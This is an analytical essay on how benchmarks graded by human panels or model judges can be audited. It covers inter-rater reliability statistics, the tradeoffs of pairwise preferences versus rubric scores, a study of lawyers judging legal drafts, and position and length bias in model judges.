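| All 168 benchmarks | | 34,285 | 25.7% | 15.1% |

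All four have more major findings than average, as we would expect from an auditor that reads the rubric literally. But these benchmarks use different graders, and there are other explanations for their rates.

PrefCleanBench, by Yeh and Li, has the highest rate of major findings but is the weakest evidence, because it has no panel. It scores a data-cleaning method by training models on the cleaned data, then evaluating them with GPT-4o and a reward model (a model trained to predict which output people will prefer). It contains nothing like a prompt for five developers to answer. Whatever the evidence collector recorded as its 116 tasks, an auditor probably would not have found a clear instruction and a matching test in them. Two other entries in the sample, BenchmarkCards and BenchRisk, are about benchmarks themselves and had major findings on 197 of 200 tasks and 26 of 27, respectively.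 Rates this close to 100% may only mean that the benchmark does not fit the audit's format.

For InterMT, Wang and colleagues list 1,948 tasks without saying which part of the project they came from. If they came from the test of models as judges, answers are graded against a stored human label. Chen and colleagues found that models agreed with human annotators about 60% of the time on single turns and less on whole conversations. A model that audits these labels would often disagree with them, and might report that the answer key is wrong. However, the conversations contain more than five images on average, and a missing or misplaced image would be a real fault.

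*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the closest of the four to the excluded field. The researchers gathered 26,070 open-ended questions that people had asked a chatbot, 58% of which asked for creative content. They had 25 people rate each of 750 responses and collected 25 judgments on each of 500 pairs. They also used 100 prompts to measure how similar different models' responses are. The 750 responses, 500 pairs and 100 prompts add up to 1,350, the number of tasks in Wang and colleagues' table, so the audit probably covered these items.

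If so, the 100 prompts have no grader for quality, and the other items have 25 human judgments that often conflict. In some pairs, the votes were spread almost evenly over all the options. An auditor could truthfully report that such an item has no single correct answer, but this would not be a fault, because Jiang and colleagues chose the questions for that reason.

GDPval tests models on office work, such as preparing spreadsheets and slides. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts in each occupation compare the results without knowing who or what had produced them. Wang and colleagues' table uses the name GDPval-AA, a version run by the company Artificial Analysis, but gives the original dataset as its source. GDPval-AA uses different graders. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a panel of models that compares outputs in pairs,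 with the results converted into chess-style Elo ratings. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, GDPval-AA first had a single model judge, and three replaced it in June 2026, after Wang and colleagues' paper had come out. The table does not show whether the auditor was considering the experts, the model judge or only the dataset.

The share of GDPval tasks with major findings is slightly below the share for professional work as a whole, but its rate of minor findings is almost three times the average, perhaps because professional assignments leave a lot to expert judgment. GDPval is the only one of the four benchmarks from which Wang and colleagues checked findings by hand, though they do not report its precision separately.

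Open-ended tasks do not always produce high rates of major findings. MLR-Bench, in which agents carry out open-ended machine-learning research and a model judge reviews the results, had major findings on only 9 of 200 tasks. So the four high rates are weak support for the exclusion. They could reflect a literal reading of the rubric, a poor fit with the audit's format, or faults in the benchmarks. Wang and colleagues release each finding with its evidence, so someone could sort the findings by the kind of evidence given. Findings based on a missing image would suggest a faulty benchmark, while those based on the lack of a correct answer would support the exclusion.

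### What an audit can still check

Much of any panel-judged task does not depend on taste. GDPval's 220 public tasks come with up to 17 reference files each, and an auditor can check whether the files open and match their description in the request. The comparisons were also meant to be blind. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from the file names but did not change the contents, and any auditor can search those contents for a model's name. They note that Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

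An auditor can make similar checks on the lighthouse task. If the prompt allowed 2,000 words but the readers enforced a limit of 1,000, an auditor who has both sets of instructions can find the contradiction without reading any stories. The auditor can also check whether the readers saw the complete text and whether the software credited each mark to the right story. If an audit reported only faults like these, its recall for them could well be much higher than its false-alarm rate. It would miss all other faults, but its flags would be worth following up.

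The exclusion is therefore right for the audit rubric as written, because nearly every clause depends on what the tests accept. But it doesn't mean that nobody can audit creative benchmarks.

A dispute about Artificial Hivemind shows how much can be checked besides taste. Jiang and colleagues argued that different models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions. In their best-known example, responses to a request for a metaphor about time form two visible clusters, one around rivers and one around weavers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, labelled what each response compared time to and grouped the responses by several methods, and none of the results matched the description of two such clusters.

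Schaeffer and colleagues also objected to the baseline. Jiang and colleagues report that responses to the same prompt usually have a similarity above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for responses paired at random from the whole collection. But two answers to one question will resemble each other more than answers to two unrelated questions, whoever writes them. Using a more demanding comparison, Schaeffer and colleagues found that much of the apparent sameness came from answering the same prompt, though some remained. They do not settle whether models are too alike, but they found measurement errors in open-ended work without having to judge whether any of the metaphors was good.

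Another, more ambitious reply to Wang and colleagues is that a panel's verdict can be a stable fact. Suppose a benchmark draws its readers from a population in which 70% would prefer story A to story B. A random panel of five will give A the majority about 84% of the time, and a panel of 25 will do so about 98% of the time. This expected vote exists before anyone votes. An auditor who could estimate it for each pair could flag every pair in which the benchmark records the wrong winner.

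The reply is correct, but no file records the expected vote, so the auditor has to recruit more readers or predict what they would say. Predictions are least reliable when a small panel is most likely to have picked the wrong winner by chance, which is when responses are similar in quality or divide readers. Jiang and colleagues compared the scores of language models, reward models and model judges with the average of 25 human ratings, and found that agreement fell substantially in both cases. Even a correct winner doesn't guarantee a sound task, since readers may agree firmly on the better of two stories when the prompt left out the length limit.

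A statistical audit like the one in Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* avoids some of this because it doesn't require anyone to interpret the stories. We could run it on the panel's marks to find prompts where usually weaker models outscore stronger ones. But the method relies on experts who can confirm that a flagged question is invalid, and an odd result on a story prompt may only mean that the prompt suits a different kind of writer.

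Finally, subjectivity is a matter of degree, so a boundary drawn around whole fields will leave out some tasks that an auditor could check and include others that it could not. GDPval's graders considered style and appearance as well as correctness, and they agreed with each other 71% of the time. Yet the most common reason for preferring the human's work was that the model had not fully followed the instructions, and an auditor can check much of that against the request. SWE-Bench Pro consists of code and tests, but OpenAI's two reviews of it did not always agree on the type of fault. Wang and colleagues also call their own severity scale "interpretive rather than mechanical".

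### Benchmarks about evaluation

Wang and colleagues also excluded benchmarks of evaluation methodology, reasoning that auditing them would be circular. These benchmarks test ways of evaluating, so the audit rubric would be measuring the kind of system that is supposed to apply it.

When a benchmark tests models as judges and one of those models audits it, a label the auditor rejects may be wrong, or the auditor may be making the error that the benchmark exists to detect. This problem does not extend to the whole benchmark, because a model that judges conversations poorly can still notice that a file is missing or that the scoring script reads the wrong column.

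Using one model in two roles does not always distort the result, either. In the study by Yeh and Li, one cleaning method used GPT-4o to decide which labels to delete, and the same version of GPT-4o then judged the models trained on the cleaned data. Despite this possible advantage, on two of the four datasets the model trained on the cleaned data won or tied less than half the time against a model trained on the uncleaned data. Deleting labels that a majority of six reward models had rejected did better on three of the four.

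Auditors usually avoid this circularity by having people check the findings, as Wang and colleagues did for their own audit. That works if the reviewer can look up the answer or rerun the script. But to check a finding that the panel undervalued a story, the reviewer has to read the story and judge it, which only adds a sixth opinion to the panel's five.

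## Measuring how far the panel can be trusted

A sixth opinion on a story is hard to interpret unless we know how much readers usually disagree. Psychologists who study creativity have had the same problem for decades, because a poem or a collage has no answer key either. One of their main methods is the consensual assessment technique, which Teresa Amabile introduced in the early 1980s.

### What agreement can prove

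*Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* (Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues, 2025) lists the technique's main rules. The judges need practical experience in the field. They work independently, don't know who made each product, and receive no criteria for creativity. They score on a numerical scale with at least three levels. Panels usually have two to forty judges, with an average of about ten. Researchers generally accept a panel whose reliability (a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1) is at least 0.7.

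The rules are strict because judges can agree for reasons unrelated to the poem. They may follow the most confident speaker if they talk before scoring, or score the poet's reputation if they know who wrote it. When judges agree without these influences, they have probably noticed the same thing in the poem.

Training produces a different kind of agreement. In *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?* (2026), two graders held two-hour sessions to settle what the criteria meant, then scored people's interpretations of poems with a reliability of 0.76. Their result shows that two people can learn to apply one standard consistently, which is what a grading rubric needs, but not that other readers would have chosen that standard.

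Untrained judges can agree on a verdict that experts would reject. Sawicki and colleagues reuse a set of 90 poems that Lamb and colleagues collected in 2015. Thirty came from *Poetry*, a leading magazine, and thirty from magazines that pay $5 to $10 a poem. The other thirty came from an online beginners' forum, where they had received no positive feedback. Non-expert judges tended to give higher ratings to poems from less prestigious venues, with a correlation of −0.33 between quality rating and venue prestige. Random scoring would have produced a correlation near zero, so these judges probably shared a taste that the editors did not.

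Sawicki and colleagues treat the venue as the ground truth, but an editorial board is a panel too. Someone building a poetry benchmark therefore has to decide whose approval should count, which no measure of agreement can determine, before working out how many people to hire.

### Four measures and how they mislead

Raw agreement is the share of outputs on which two judges give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but it includes agreement by chance. Two judges who toss coins to pass or fail each output will agree about half the time.

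Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each label, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

If two judges each use two labels equally often, chance agreement (pₑ) is 0.5, so 70% raw agreement gives a kappa of 0.4. But the same 70% can be worse than chance. Suppose each judge passes 85 stories out of 100, and they agree on 70 passes but never fail the same story. Chance agreement is then 74.5%, and kappa is −0.18.

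*BLUEPRINT Rebuilding a Legacy* (2026) had people judge the relevance of engineering documents to search queries on a three-level scale. One pair of raters agreed on 77.2% of items and had a kappa of 0.36. Another pair agreed on slightly fewer, 76.7%, but had a kappa of 0.51. The kappas differ because chance agreement, calculated from these figures, was about 64% for the first pair and 52% for the second.

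Kappa can be low when one label is rare, even if readers agree on most items. If two readers each pass 95 stories out of 100 and agree on 91 passes and one fail, their raw agreement is 92% but their kappa is only 0.16. The low kappa reflects how rarely they agree on which stories should fail, but it describes the typical verdict poorly. Publishing both figures, along with how often each label occurs, addresses this problem. *Exposía* (2026), a study of how instructors mark students' research proposals, reports score distributions for criteria where a few scores dominate.

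Ordinary kappa also gives every disagreement the same weight, so a 9 against an 8 counts the same as a 9 against a 2. Weighted kappa gives partial credit when two scores are close. Weighting raised the two kappas in the engineering example to 0.49 and 0.69.

Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible, because it works with any number of judges, allows for missing ratings, and uses whatever measure of distance suits the scale. It is

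α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same output and Dₑ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn from the whole collection. The two lighthouse stories from earlier, with marks of 9, 8, 8, 3, 2 and 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, have an alpha of about −0.13 if distance is the squared difference. That may seem harsh, since the readers of the second story agreed perfectly. But the two averages are identical, so the marks do nothing to tell the stories apart. Alpha can therefore be low because the judges are careless, or because the outputs are equally good.

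The intraclass correlation has the same property. It is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the outputs:

ICC = variance between outputs / total variance.

Software offers several versions of the intraclass correlation (ICC), and they can give very different results. One version is lower if a judge always marks two points below everyone else, while another is unaffected because the ranking stays the same. Some versions measure the reliability of a single judge's scores and others that of the whole panel's average, which is always more reliable if the judges agree at all. Readers can't fully interpret "ICC = 0.7" unless the paper names the version.

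In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts scored packages of instructions for AI agents that do medical research, without first calibrating their scoring. Their single-rater intraclass correlation was 0.30, and their scores differed by 13.8 points on average. Experts on technical material can evidently disagree as much as readers of fiction do.

### How many raters are enough

A low figure for one judge doesn't rule out a good panel. If r is the reliability of one judge, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k judges:

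R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.3 and five judges, this is 1.5 / 2.2, or 0.68. The last column of the table is √R, the highest correlation any predictor could be expected to reach with the panel's average. Even someone who knew exactly what the whole population of readers thinks would have a correlation below 1, because a small panel's average contains chance variation.

| Judges | Reliability of their average | Highest correlation for a perfect predictor |
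|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 25 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

If a single judge's reliability is 0.3, a correlation of 0.8 with a five-person panel is close to the best possible, while the same correlation with a 25-person panel leaves room for improvement.

The formula assumes that the judges are interchangeable and that their errors are independent. It also requires a good estimate of r. The estimate of 0.30 in *MedSkillAudit* has a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.49, so the reliability of five such experts could be between 0.30 and 0.83. Pilot studies with two judges and a few dozen outputs are therefore a weak basis for choosing a panel size.

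When choosing between two stories, a small panel can pick the less popular one by chance, especially if readers overall are closely divided. If 60% of all readers prefer story A to story B, a random panel of five will favour B about 32% of the time, and a panel of 25 about 15% of the time. If five-person panels chose the winners for a benchmark made entirely of such pairs, a model that always picked the story most readers prefer would score about 68%.

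Larger majorities are also more reliable. For these pairs, the panel picks the less popular story in 40% of 3–2 votes but in only about 12% of 5–0 votes. A benchmark that stores just the winner loses this information.

### The expert graders of GDPval

GDPval, the benchmark of office work, is a good test of these ideas because its graders are professionals who spent over an hour on each comparison. Patwardhan and colleagues score a verdict as 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if the grader prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. They define the agreement between two verdicts as 1 minus the difference between their scores. Agreement averages 70.8% between two experts and 65.7% between the automated grader and an expert.

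These percentages make agreement look stronger than it is, because ties earn half credit. A grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. If models and humans win about equally often and ties are rare, chance agreement is also about 50%. Correcting for chance, as kappa does, then gives about 0.42 for the experts and 0.31 for the automated grader. The five-point gap between them is about a quarter of the experts' agreement beyond chance.

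Patwardhan and colleagues don't correct for chance agreement, saying that kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are less directly applicable because the scores are ordered. This is a weak reason, since weighted kappa and alpha can both handle ordered scores. The omission also affects how we read their finding that agreement is higher on the work of less capable models. They explain that this work is easier to tell apart from an expert's. That may be so, but chance agreement also rises when one side usually wins. If the human wins 80% of the time, two graders who ignored the work and each picked the human at random 80% of the time would agree on 68% of comparisons.

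An automated grader may be able to agree with an expert more often than the experts agree with each other, which is 70.8% of the time. *MedSkillAudit* calls human agreement a "realistic reference ceiling", but the quirks of both experts affect that figure, and a grader that predicted the majority's choice would have no quirks of its own. Ignoring ties, suppose the experts split about 82 to 18 on every comparison. Two of them would agree 71% of the time, but a grader that always sided with the majority would agree with a random expert 82% of the time. If the experts were instead unanimous on 42% of comparisons and evenly split on the rest, even a perfect grader would reach only 71%. The true limit lies between these two figures, and locating it requires comparisons with many human graders.

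OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) describes the automated grader as experimental and not yet as reliable as expert graders, and OpenAI doesn't use it in place of people.

Evidence that a panel measures something useful can also come from sources other than agreement among graders. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) reports that larger gains on GDPval are associated with faster growth in the use of frontier models. This is only an association and can't show that any particular verdict is correct, but it does compare the benchmark with model use rather than with more graders.

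### Two panels with opposite verdicts

A study of very short stories shows what can go wrong even when a panel is fairly reliable. Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2024), in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, asked 60 people and 60 language models to write stories of roughly five sentences using three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". Removing unsuitable entries left 431 stories.

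Two panels rated the stories without being told who had written them. The "experts" were two psychology graduate students with creative-writing experience. The non-experts were 96 people recruited online, and each of 273 stories was rated by five of them. The table gives the average creativity score out of 5 and the range of intraclass correlations across the qualities each panel judged.

| Panel | Human stories | AI stories | Intraclass correlation |
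|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 3.58 | 2.33 | 0.62 to 0.90 |
| Five non-experts per story | 2.45 | 3.65 | 0.43 to 0.71 |

Each panel separated the two groups of stories by more than a point, in opposite directions. More raters of either kind would only have made the contradiction clearer. (Three model judges agreed with one another more closely than either panel did, and they sided with the non-experts.)

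The description of the panels doesn't specify whether the correlations are for one judge or for the panel's average. If the non-experts' range of 0.43 to 0.71 is for the average of five people, one person's reliability is only about 0.13 to 0.33. If it is for one person, the average of five has a reliability of 0.79 to 0.92.

Ismayilzada and colleagues looked for features that predicted each panel's scores. The experts gave higher marks to stories that differed in meaning from others written from the same three words. The non-experts gave such stories lower marks and preferred those with a larger number of different words. The AI stories were longer and wordier, and they often shared themes and stock phrases, such as "In the heart of the", which appeared 33 times.

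Ismayilzada and colleagues conclude that complex language can make stories seem more creative than they are to untrained readers. But each expert also read all 431 stories, while the non-experts rated about 14 each on average. Someone who has read hundreds of stories from the same prompts will notice that many are alike, which someone who has read 14 may miss. The reversal could therefore come partly from exposure instead of expertise. Giving some non-experts the full set and some experts only a handful could separate the two effects.

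The experts could tell whether a person or a machine wrote a story 94% of the time, so a dislike of AI writing might have lowered the scores they gave the AI stories. The non-experts were right 81% of the time and still preferred the AI stories, so recognising a machine's work does not by itself lead people to mark it down.

Which panel is better for a benchmark depends on what the score is supposed to predict. Readers who see one story at a time resemble the public using a chatbot. The experts are more like an editor choosing from a pile of submissions, who will care if the tenth story has the same plot as the first nine.

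### Noise and taste

Some disagreement about stories is noise, caused by things like a reader's tiredness or the story they read just before. The rest comes from lasting differences in taste, which would remain if everyone read the stories again.

A study of essay marking found a good deal of the second kind. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton had 53 readers from six fields, including English teachers, lawyers and business executives, sort 300 student essays into nine grades without any criteria. A third of the essays received all nine grades, and the median correlation between two readers was 0.31. The disagreement followed a pattern, with different groups of readers responding mainly to ideas, mechanics such as spelling, organisation, wording, or style.

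Suppose a panel included equal numbers of readers who care about ideas and readers who care about spelling. Adding readers would make the panel's average more stable, as the Spearman-Brown formula shows, but the two groups would still disagree. Likewise, if 40% of readers prefer story B, a panel of a million would measure that share very precisely, but readers would remain just as divided.

Measuring how much of the disagreement is taste requires the same people to judge the same outputs twice, far enough apart to forget their first marks. Suppose a reader's two sets of marks correlate at 0.7, while the marks of two different readers correlate at 0.3. About 30% of the variation is then common to all readers, 40% is stable personal taste, and 30% is noise. If each reader judged the outputs enough times for the noise to average out, two readers' average marks would still correlate at only 0.43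 (0.3 divided by 0.7). A panel that judges each output once can't separate taste from noise, however large it is.

### A full record of votes or a single winner

The dataset behind *Artificial Hivemind* is unusual in having enough votes per item to show how opinion divides. It has 25, while Jiang and colleagues point out that preference datasets often have only about three. Schaeffer and colleagues' objections to the similarity results do not concern these votes.

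Jiang and colleagues measure the spread of answers with Shannon entropy, which is zero when everyone gives the same answer and highest when answers are split evenly among the options. The values for the pairwise preferences cluster towards the high end, so close calls and split opinions were common.

Entropy takes no account of the order of the scale. Marks of 9, 8, 8, 3 and 2 have the same entropy as marks of 9, 8, 8, 7 and 6, though only the first set describes a story that some readers disliked. For pairs, Jiang and colleagues also use a second measure:

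disagreement = 1 − (votes for the more popular response + half the ties) / all votes.

If all 25 people call a pair a tie, the measure is 0.50, slightly more than the 0.48 for a 13–12 split. It therefore can't distinguish people who agree that two responses are equally good from people who disagree about which is better. Anyone using such data should keep the original counts.

The votes also help to interpret one of the main findings, that models' scores match human ratings less well on responses of similar quality. Some decline would occur even for a perfect predictor. Suppose one rater's reliability is 0.3 across all responses, and we keep only a subset with a fifth of the original variance in real quality. The reliability of a 25-person average falls from 0.91 to 0.68, and the highest possible correlation falls from 0.96 to 0.83. A fair test would estimate this limit for each subset, for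 example by correlating the average of 12 raters with the average of the other 13 and adjusting for the smaller panels, and would attribute only the further decline to the models.

In *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation* (2022), Barbara Plank argues for keeping the full spread of annotators' labels. Plank argues that annotators often disagree because an item is ambiguous or because people have different and equally reasonable views, and that using a single label treats this disagreement as error. Plank uses the term "human label variation" to avoid that assumption. In a panel-judged benchmark, the vote counts show which recorded winners had clear support and let a researcher check whether the readers who disagreed had something in common.

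The usual reply is that a leaderboard needs one number because developers can't choose between models using hundreds of bar charts. Chance errors on individual prompts also matter less when a benchmark averages over many prompts.

A leaderboard can give each model a single score without picking a winner for each prompt. Suppose 60% of readers prefer model A's story to model B's on every prompt. If the leaderboard reports the average share of votes, A scores about 60% with a panel of any size. If it reports how often A wins the majority, A scores 68% with five readers per prompt, 85% with 25, and almost 100% with thousands. The majority score depends on the size of the panel as well as on the models, so it can't be compared between benchmarks with panels of different sizes. The average share doesn't have this problem, and ranking models by it is just as easy.

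A limited budget forces a tradeoff between a precise leaderboard and a thorough audit. If the budget covers 1,000 judgments, 1,000 prompts with one reader each usually give the most precise overall score. An auditor would prefer 40 prompts with 25 readers each, because disagreement shows only when several readers judge the same prompt. One compromise is to assign 25 readers to a random sample of the prompts and one reader to each of the rest.

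Averaging over different kinds of reader can also hide an important disagreement. Each of the two panels in the short-story study had a clear favourite, but if we give them equal weight, the human stories score 3.02 for creativity and the AI stories 2.99, which a leaderboard would show as a tie.

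## Grading by pairwise preference

A benchmark can ask its graders to compare pieces of work instead of marking each one. GDPval's graders, for instance, said which of two pieces was better or called a tie. Education researchers call this method comparative judgment. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JUDGMENTBENCH*, trace it to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's 1927 observation that people tell two things apart more reliably than they put a value on one thing by itself.

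One likely reason is that a mark depends on both the story and how the reader uses the scale. If one reader always marks two points lower than another, a 6 from the first and an 8 from the second may express the same opinion. When the stricter reader compares two stories instead, the strictness applies to both and cancels out. The reader also doesn't have to remember what earned a 7 forty stories ago. Differences in taste remain, though, and a reader who loves ghost stories will favour them under either method.

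### From votes to a ranking

Thurstone assumed that a person's impression of an item varies from one occasion to the next, so the better item usually wins a comparison but not always. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a simpler formula for the same situation, and researchers still use it to turn votes into ratings. If item A has strength a and item B has strength b, then

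P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)).

Writing p for this probability and rearranging gives the gap between the two strengths:

a − b = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The right-hand side is the log-odds. If A wins 66.9% of its comparisons with B, the odds are 0.669 / 0.331, or about 2.02 to 1, and the gap is ln 2.02, or about 0.70. An even split gives a gap of zero, and a 90% win rate gives 2.20. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) uses the chess-style Elo scale for its rankings, and on that scale a gap of 0.70 is about 122 points.

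Gaps between scores add, so if A is 0.70 above B, and B is 0.70 above C, then A is 1.40 above C and should beat it about 80% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. A leaderboard can therefore rank many models without collecting votes on every pair.

Real votes seldom fit the formula exactly, so a computer looks for the strengths that make the observed votes most likely. Suppose each pair of stories gets 10 votes, and A beats B in 7, B beats C in 7, and A beats C in only 6. The best-fitting strengths imply win rates of 60%, 60% and 70% for these pairs. They reproduce each story's total wins (13, 10 and 7) but none of the three results. An auditor who receives only the final ratings can't see that A did worse against C, the weakest story, than against B.

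### A test with 51 lawyers

It is hard to test whether preferences or scores measure quality better, because each method is a definition of quality. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by creating differences in quality and checking which method recovered them.

The researchers took 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, a private benchmark from the legal-AI company Harvey. Sixteen concern transactions and 14 concern litigation. The tasks include rewriting an indemnification clause and listing the harms alleged in a deposition. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote responses at three levels, which the researchers labelled intermediate, good and excellent. The prompts differed only in a profile that set the level for six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance. The model wrote 50 versions at each level, so two lawyers rarely read the same text.

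Yang and colleagues deliberately kept the quality differences subtle. In a trial run, GPT-5.4 preferred excellent responses to good ones 69% of the time, and good ones to intermediate ones 67% of the time. Some other ways of varying quality produced up to 90% agreement, which could have made the comparisons too easy.

The 51 lawyers had a median of 10 years' experience. On each task, a lawyer saw one response from each level and either compared all three pairs or scored each response with a rubric that legal experts had written for that task. The lawyers alternated between the two methods.

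| Measure | Preferences | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments collected | 1,530 | 1,539 |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single judgments that favoured the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Tasks that ranked good above intermediate | 93% | 60% |
| Tasks that ranked excellent above good | 83% | 53% |
| Tasks that ranked excellent above intermediate | 97% | 57% |
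| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

A rank correlation of 1 means a method put all three levels in the intended order, and 0 means its order was unrelated to the intended one. The rubrics' 54.2% for single judgments counts tied scores as half. The preferences' 66.9% is 12.7 points higher (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 18.6 points), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

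The time saving may not carry over to larger benchmarks. Three responses form three pairs, so the lawyers made three judgments under either method. Ten responses form 45 pairs, and even with the Bradley-Terry formula, a benchmark needs enough votes to link all the responses. The lawyers had also read both responses before the third comparison, which may explain some of the speed.

### How a modest win rate becomes an accurate ranking

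Preferences look vastly better than rubrics by rank correlation, but moderately better by win rate. Most of this difference comes from pooling votes into rankings. The 1,530 preferences cover three pairs of levels on each of 30 tasks, which is 17 votes per pair. If each vote is independent and has a 66.9% chance of favouring the higher level, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. The rankings in the table came close to this, with 91% of pairs right on average.

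If each vote has a 54.2% chance of being right, a majority vote of 17 would be right only about 64% of the time. This is a rough guide to the rubric rankings, which compare average scores instead of counting votes and were right for 57% of pairs. A 13-point difference between single judgments thus becomes a much larger difference between rankings.

The rank correlation is the better guide for a benchmark that pools many votes, but the 66.9% figure is more relevant to someone who asks one lawyer which of two drafts to send.

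Pooling votes helps only if most voters tend to prefer the better answer. Yang and colleagues point out that adding scorers cannot fix a rubric that rewards the wrong things, because their average converges to the ranking the rubric implies. The same is true of a panel whose members share a bias.

A lawyer's choice of level matched the majority of the other lawyers in 66.2% of cases, and two lawyers made the same choice only 55.3% of the time. If each lawyer had independently chosen the higher level 66.9% of the time, two of them would have agreed about 55.7% of the time, so their shared lean towards the higher level can account for all of their agreement. The lawyers usually read different versions, so these figures describe agreement about levels rather than about particular texts.

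### Length and the intended order

The higher-level response had more words in 99.3% of the comparisons, so a judge who only counted words would have recovered the intended order almost perfectly. The lawyers clearly did more than count words, but length could still have swayed them.

Yang and colleagues tested this by reversing the difference in length. They kept each excellent response and had the model write a new, longer version of its weaker rival. If the excellent response had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version had to be about 3,000 words. Twelve of the original lawyers then judged 300 of these altered pairs. They had preferred the excellent response 70.3% of the time in the original pairs, but only 43.7% of the time in the altered ones.

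A simple model separates the two influences. Let L be the advantage associated with being longer and Q the advantage from everything else. Then

- before the reversal, 0.5 + Q + L = 0.703;
- after the reversal, 0.5 + Q − L = 0.437.

Solving these gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070. Length is therefore associated with about 66% of the original advantage above chance, with a wide confidence interval of roughly 44% to 94%. The model predicts that lawyers would prefer the excellent response 57% of the time if both responses were the same length. At that rate, the majority of 17 votes would pick the excellent response about 72% of the time instead of 93%.

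This doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased, because a longer legal analysis may cover more exceptions and so be more useful, and the rewritten responses may have gained substance as well as length. The model also assumes that being longer helps a response as much as being shorter hurts it.

The intended order may not be the true order of quality either. Yang and colleagues set it by prompting, and all six qualities rose and fell together, which is unusual in real legal work. A lawyer who preferred a lower-level response may have been right. Lawyers with at least 20 years' experience favoured the higher level only 55.7% of the time, compared with 74.6% for those with three years or less. There were only seven lawyers in the first group and three in the second, but we would not expect this pattern if the order captured what experts value.

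The rubrics may also have poorly matched the differences the prompts created. On about three-quarters of comparisons, responses from two different levels earned the same points on a criterion. Yang and colleagues examined 84 criteria from five of the rubrics and found that 80% related to one of the six qualities, mostly completeness. Where several lawyers scored the same response, the reliability of their scores was 0.44, so the scores were not random and may have measured something real that differed little between the levels. The experiment therefore shows that preferences beat these rubrics, but not whether better rubrics could have done as well.

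### When a model makes the comparison

Yang and colleagues repeated the test with eight model judges, all of which recovered the intended order better by comparing than by using the rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 favoured the higher level in 89.0% of its comparisons and 46.5% of its rubric judgments, and GPT-5.4 did so in 59.9% and 42.7%. We can't conclude that Claude Opus 4.8 is a better judge than the lawyers, since any judge that follows length closely would do well on this test.

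GPT-5.4's rubric scores failed because it deducted more points from better responses. The points it awarded averaged 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 for the three levels, from worst to best, but its deductions for faults averaged 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0, leaving net scores of 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. Without the deductions, it ranked excellent responses above intermediate ones on 83% of tasks instead of 37%. Removing the lawyers' deductions hardly changed their rankings.

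A model judge can also be influenced by which response it reads first. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured this position bias in 21 model judges from nine providers. They showed each pair in both orders, so a fair judge would favour neither position, and measured bias as the distance between one half and the share of comparisons that the first response won. They also measured repeatability by running the same comparisons several times. The table shows five of the judges. MT-Bench contains human preferences between answers in conversations, and JudgeBench contains pairs in which one response is objectively correct.

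| Judge | Repeatability (maximum 1) | Position bias | Verdicts that changed with the order, MT-Bench | Verdicts that changed with the order, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |

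Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had repeatability above 0.95 and position bias above 0.10. High repeatability doesn't rule out position bias, because a judge that always chose the first response would be perfectly repeatable. Someone who tested only whether a judge gives the same verdict twice would have rated these two the most trustworthy in the table.

A low position bias can also mislead. Minimax M2.7 had almost none overall, yet 18.1% of its verdicts on MT-Bench changed when the order of the responses was reversed. Some of these changes may have favoured the first response and others the second, cancelling out in the average, and some were probably random. An auditor should therefore look at both columns.

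The usual remedy for order bias is to judge every pair in both orders and average the results. If the two verdicts conflict, the pair counts as a tie or a close call. Randomising the order needs half as many judgments and prevents one model from gaining an overall advantage, but the order may still affect the recorded winner of any single pair.

Norman and colleagues ran these tests in March and April 2026 and switched off or limited the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could. Judges that reason before answering might behave differently.

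The evidence on length bias is mixed. Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between a judge's verdict and the difference in length was below 0.011 for all 21 judges on MT-Bench, though they warn that they used only one set of instructions. In JudgmentBench, a statistical model that used only surface features, such as word count and the number of headings, predicted which responses GPT-5.4-mini preferred on new tasks with a score of 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For GPT-5.4 the score was 0.57. But longer responses in JudgmentBench also tended to be better, so a judge could favor them without being biased toward length.

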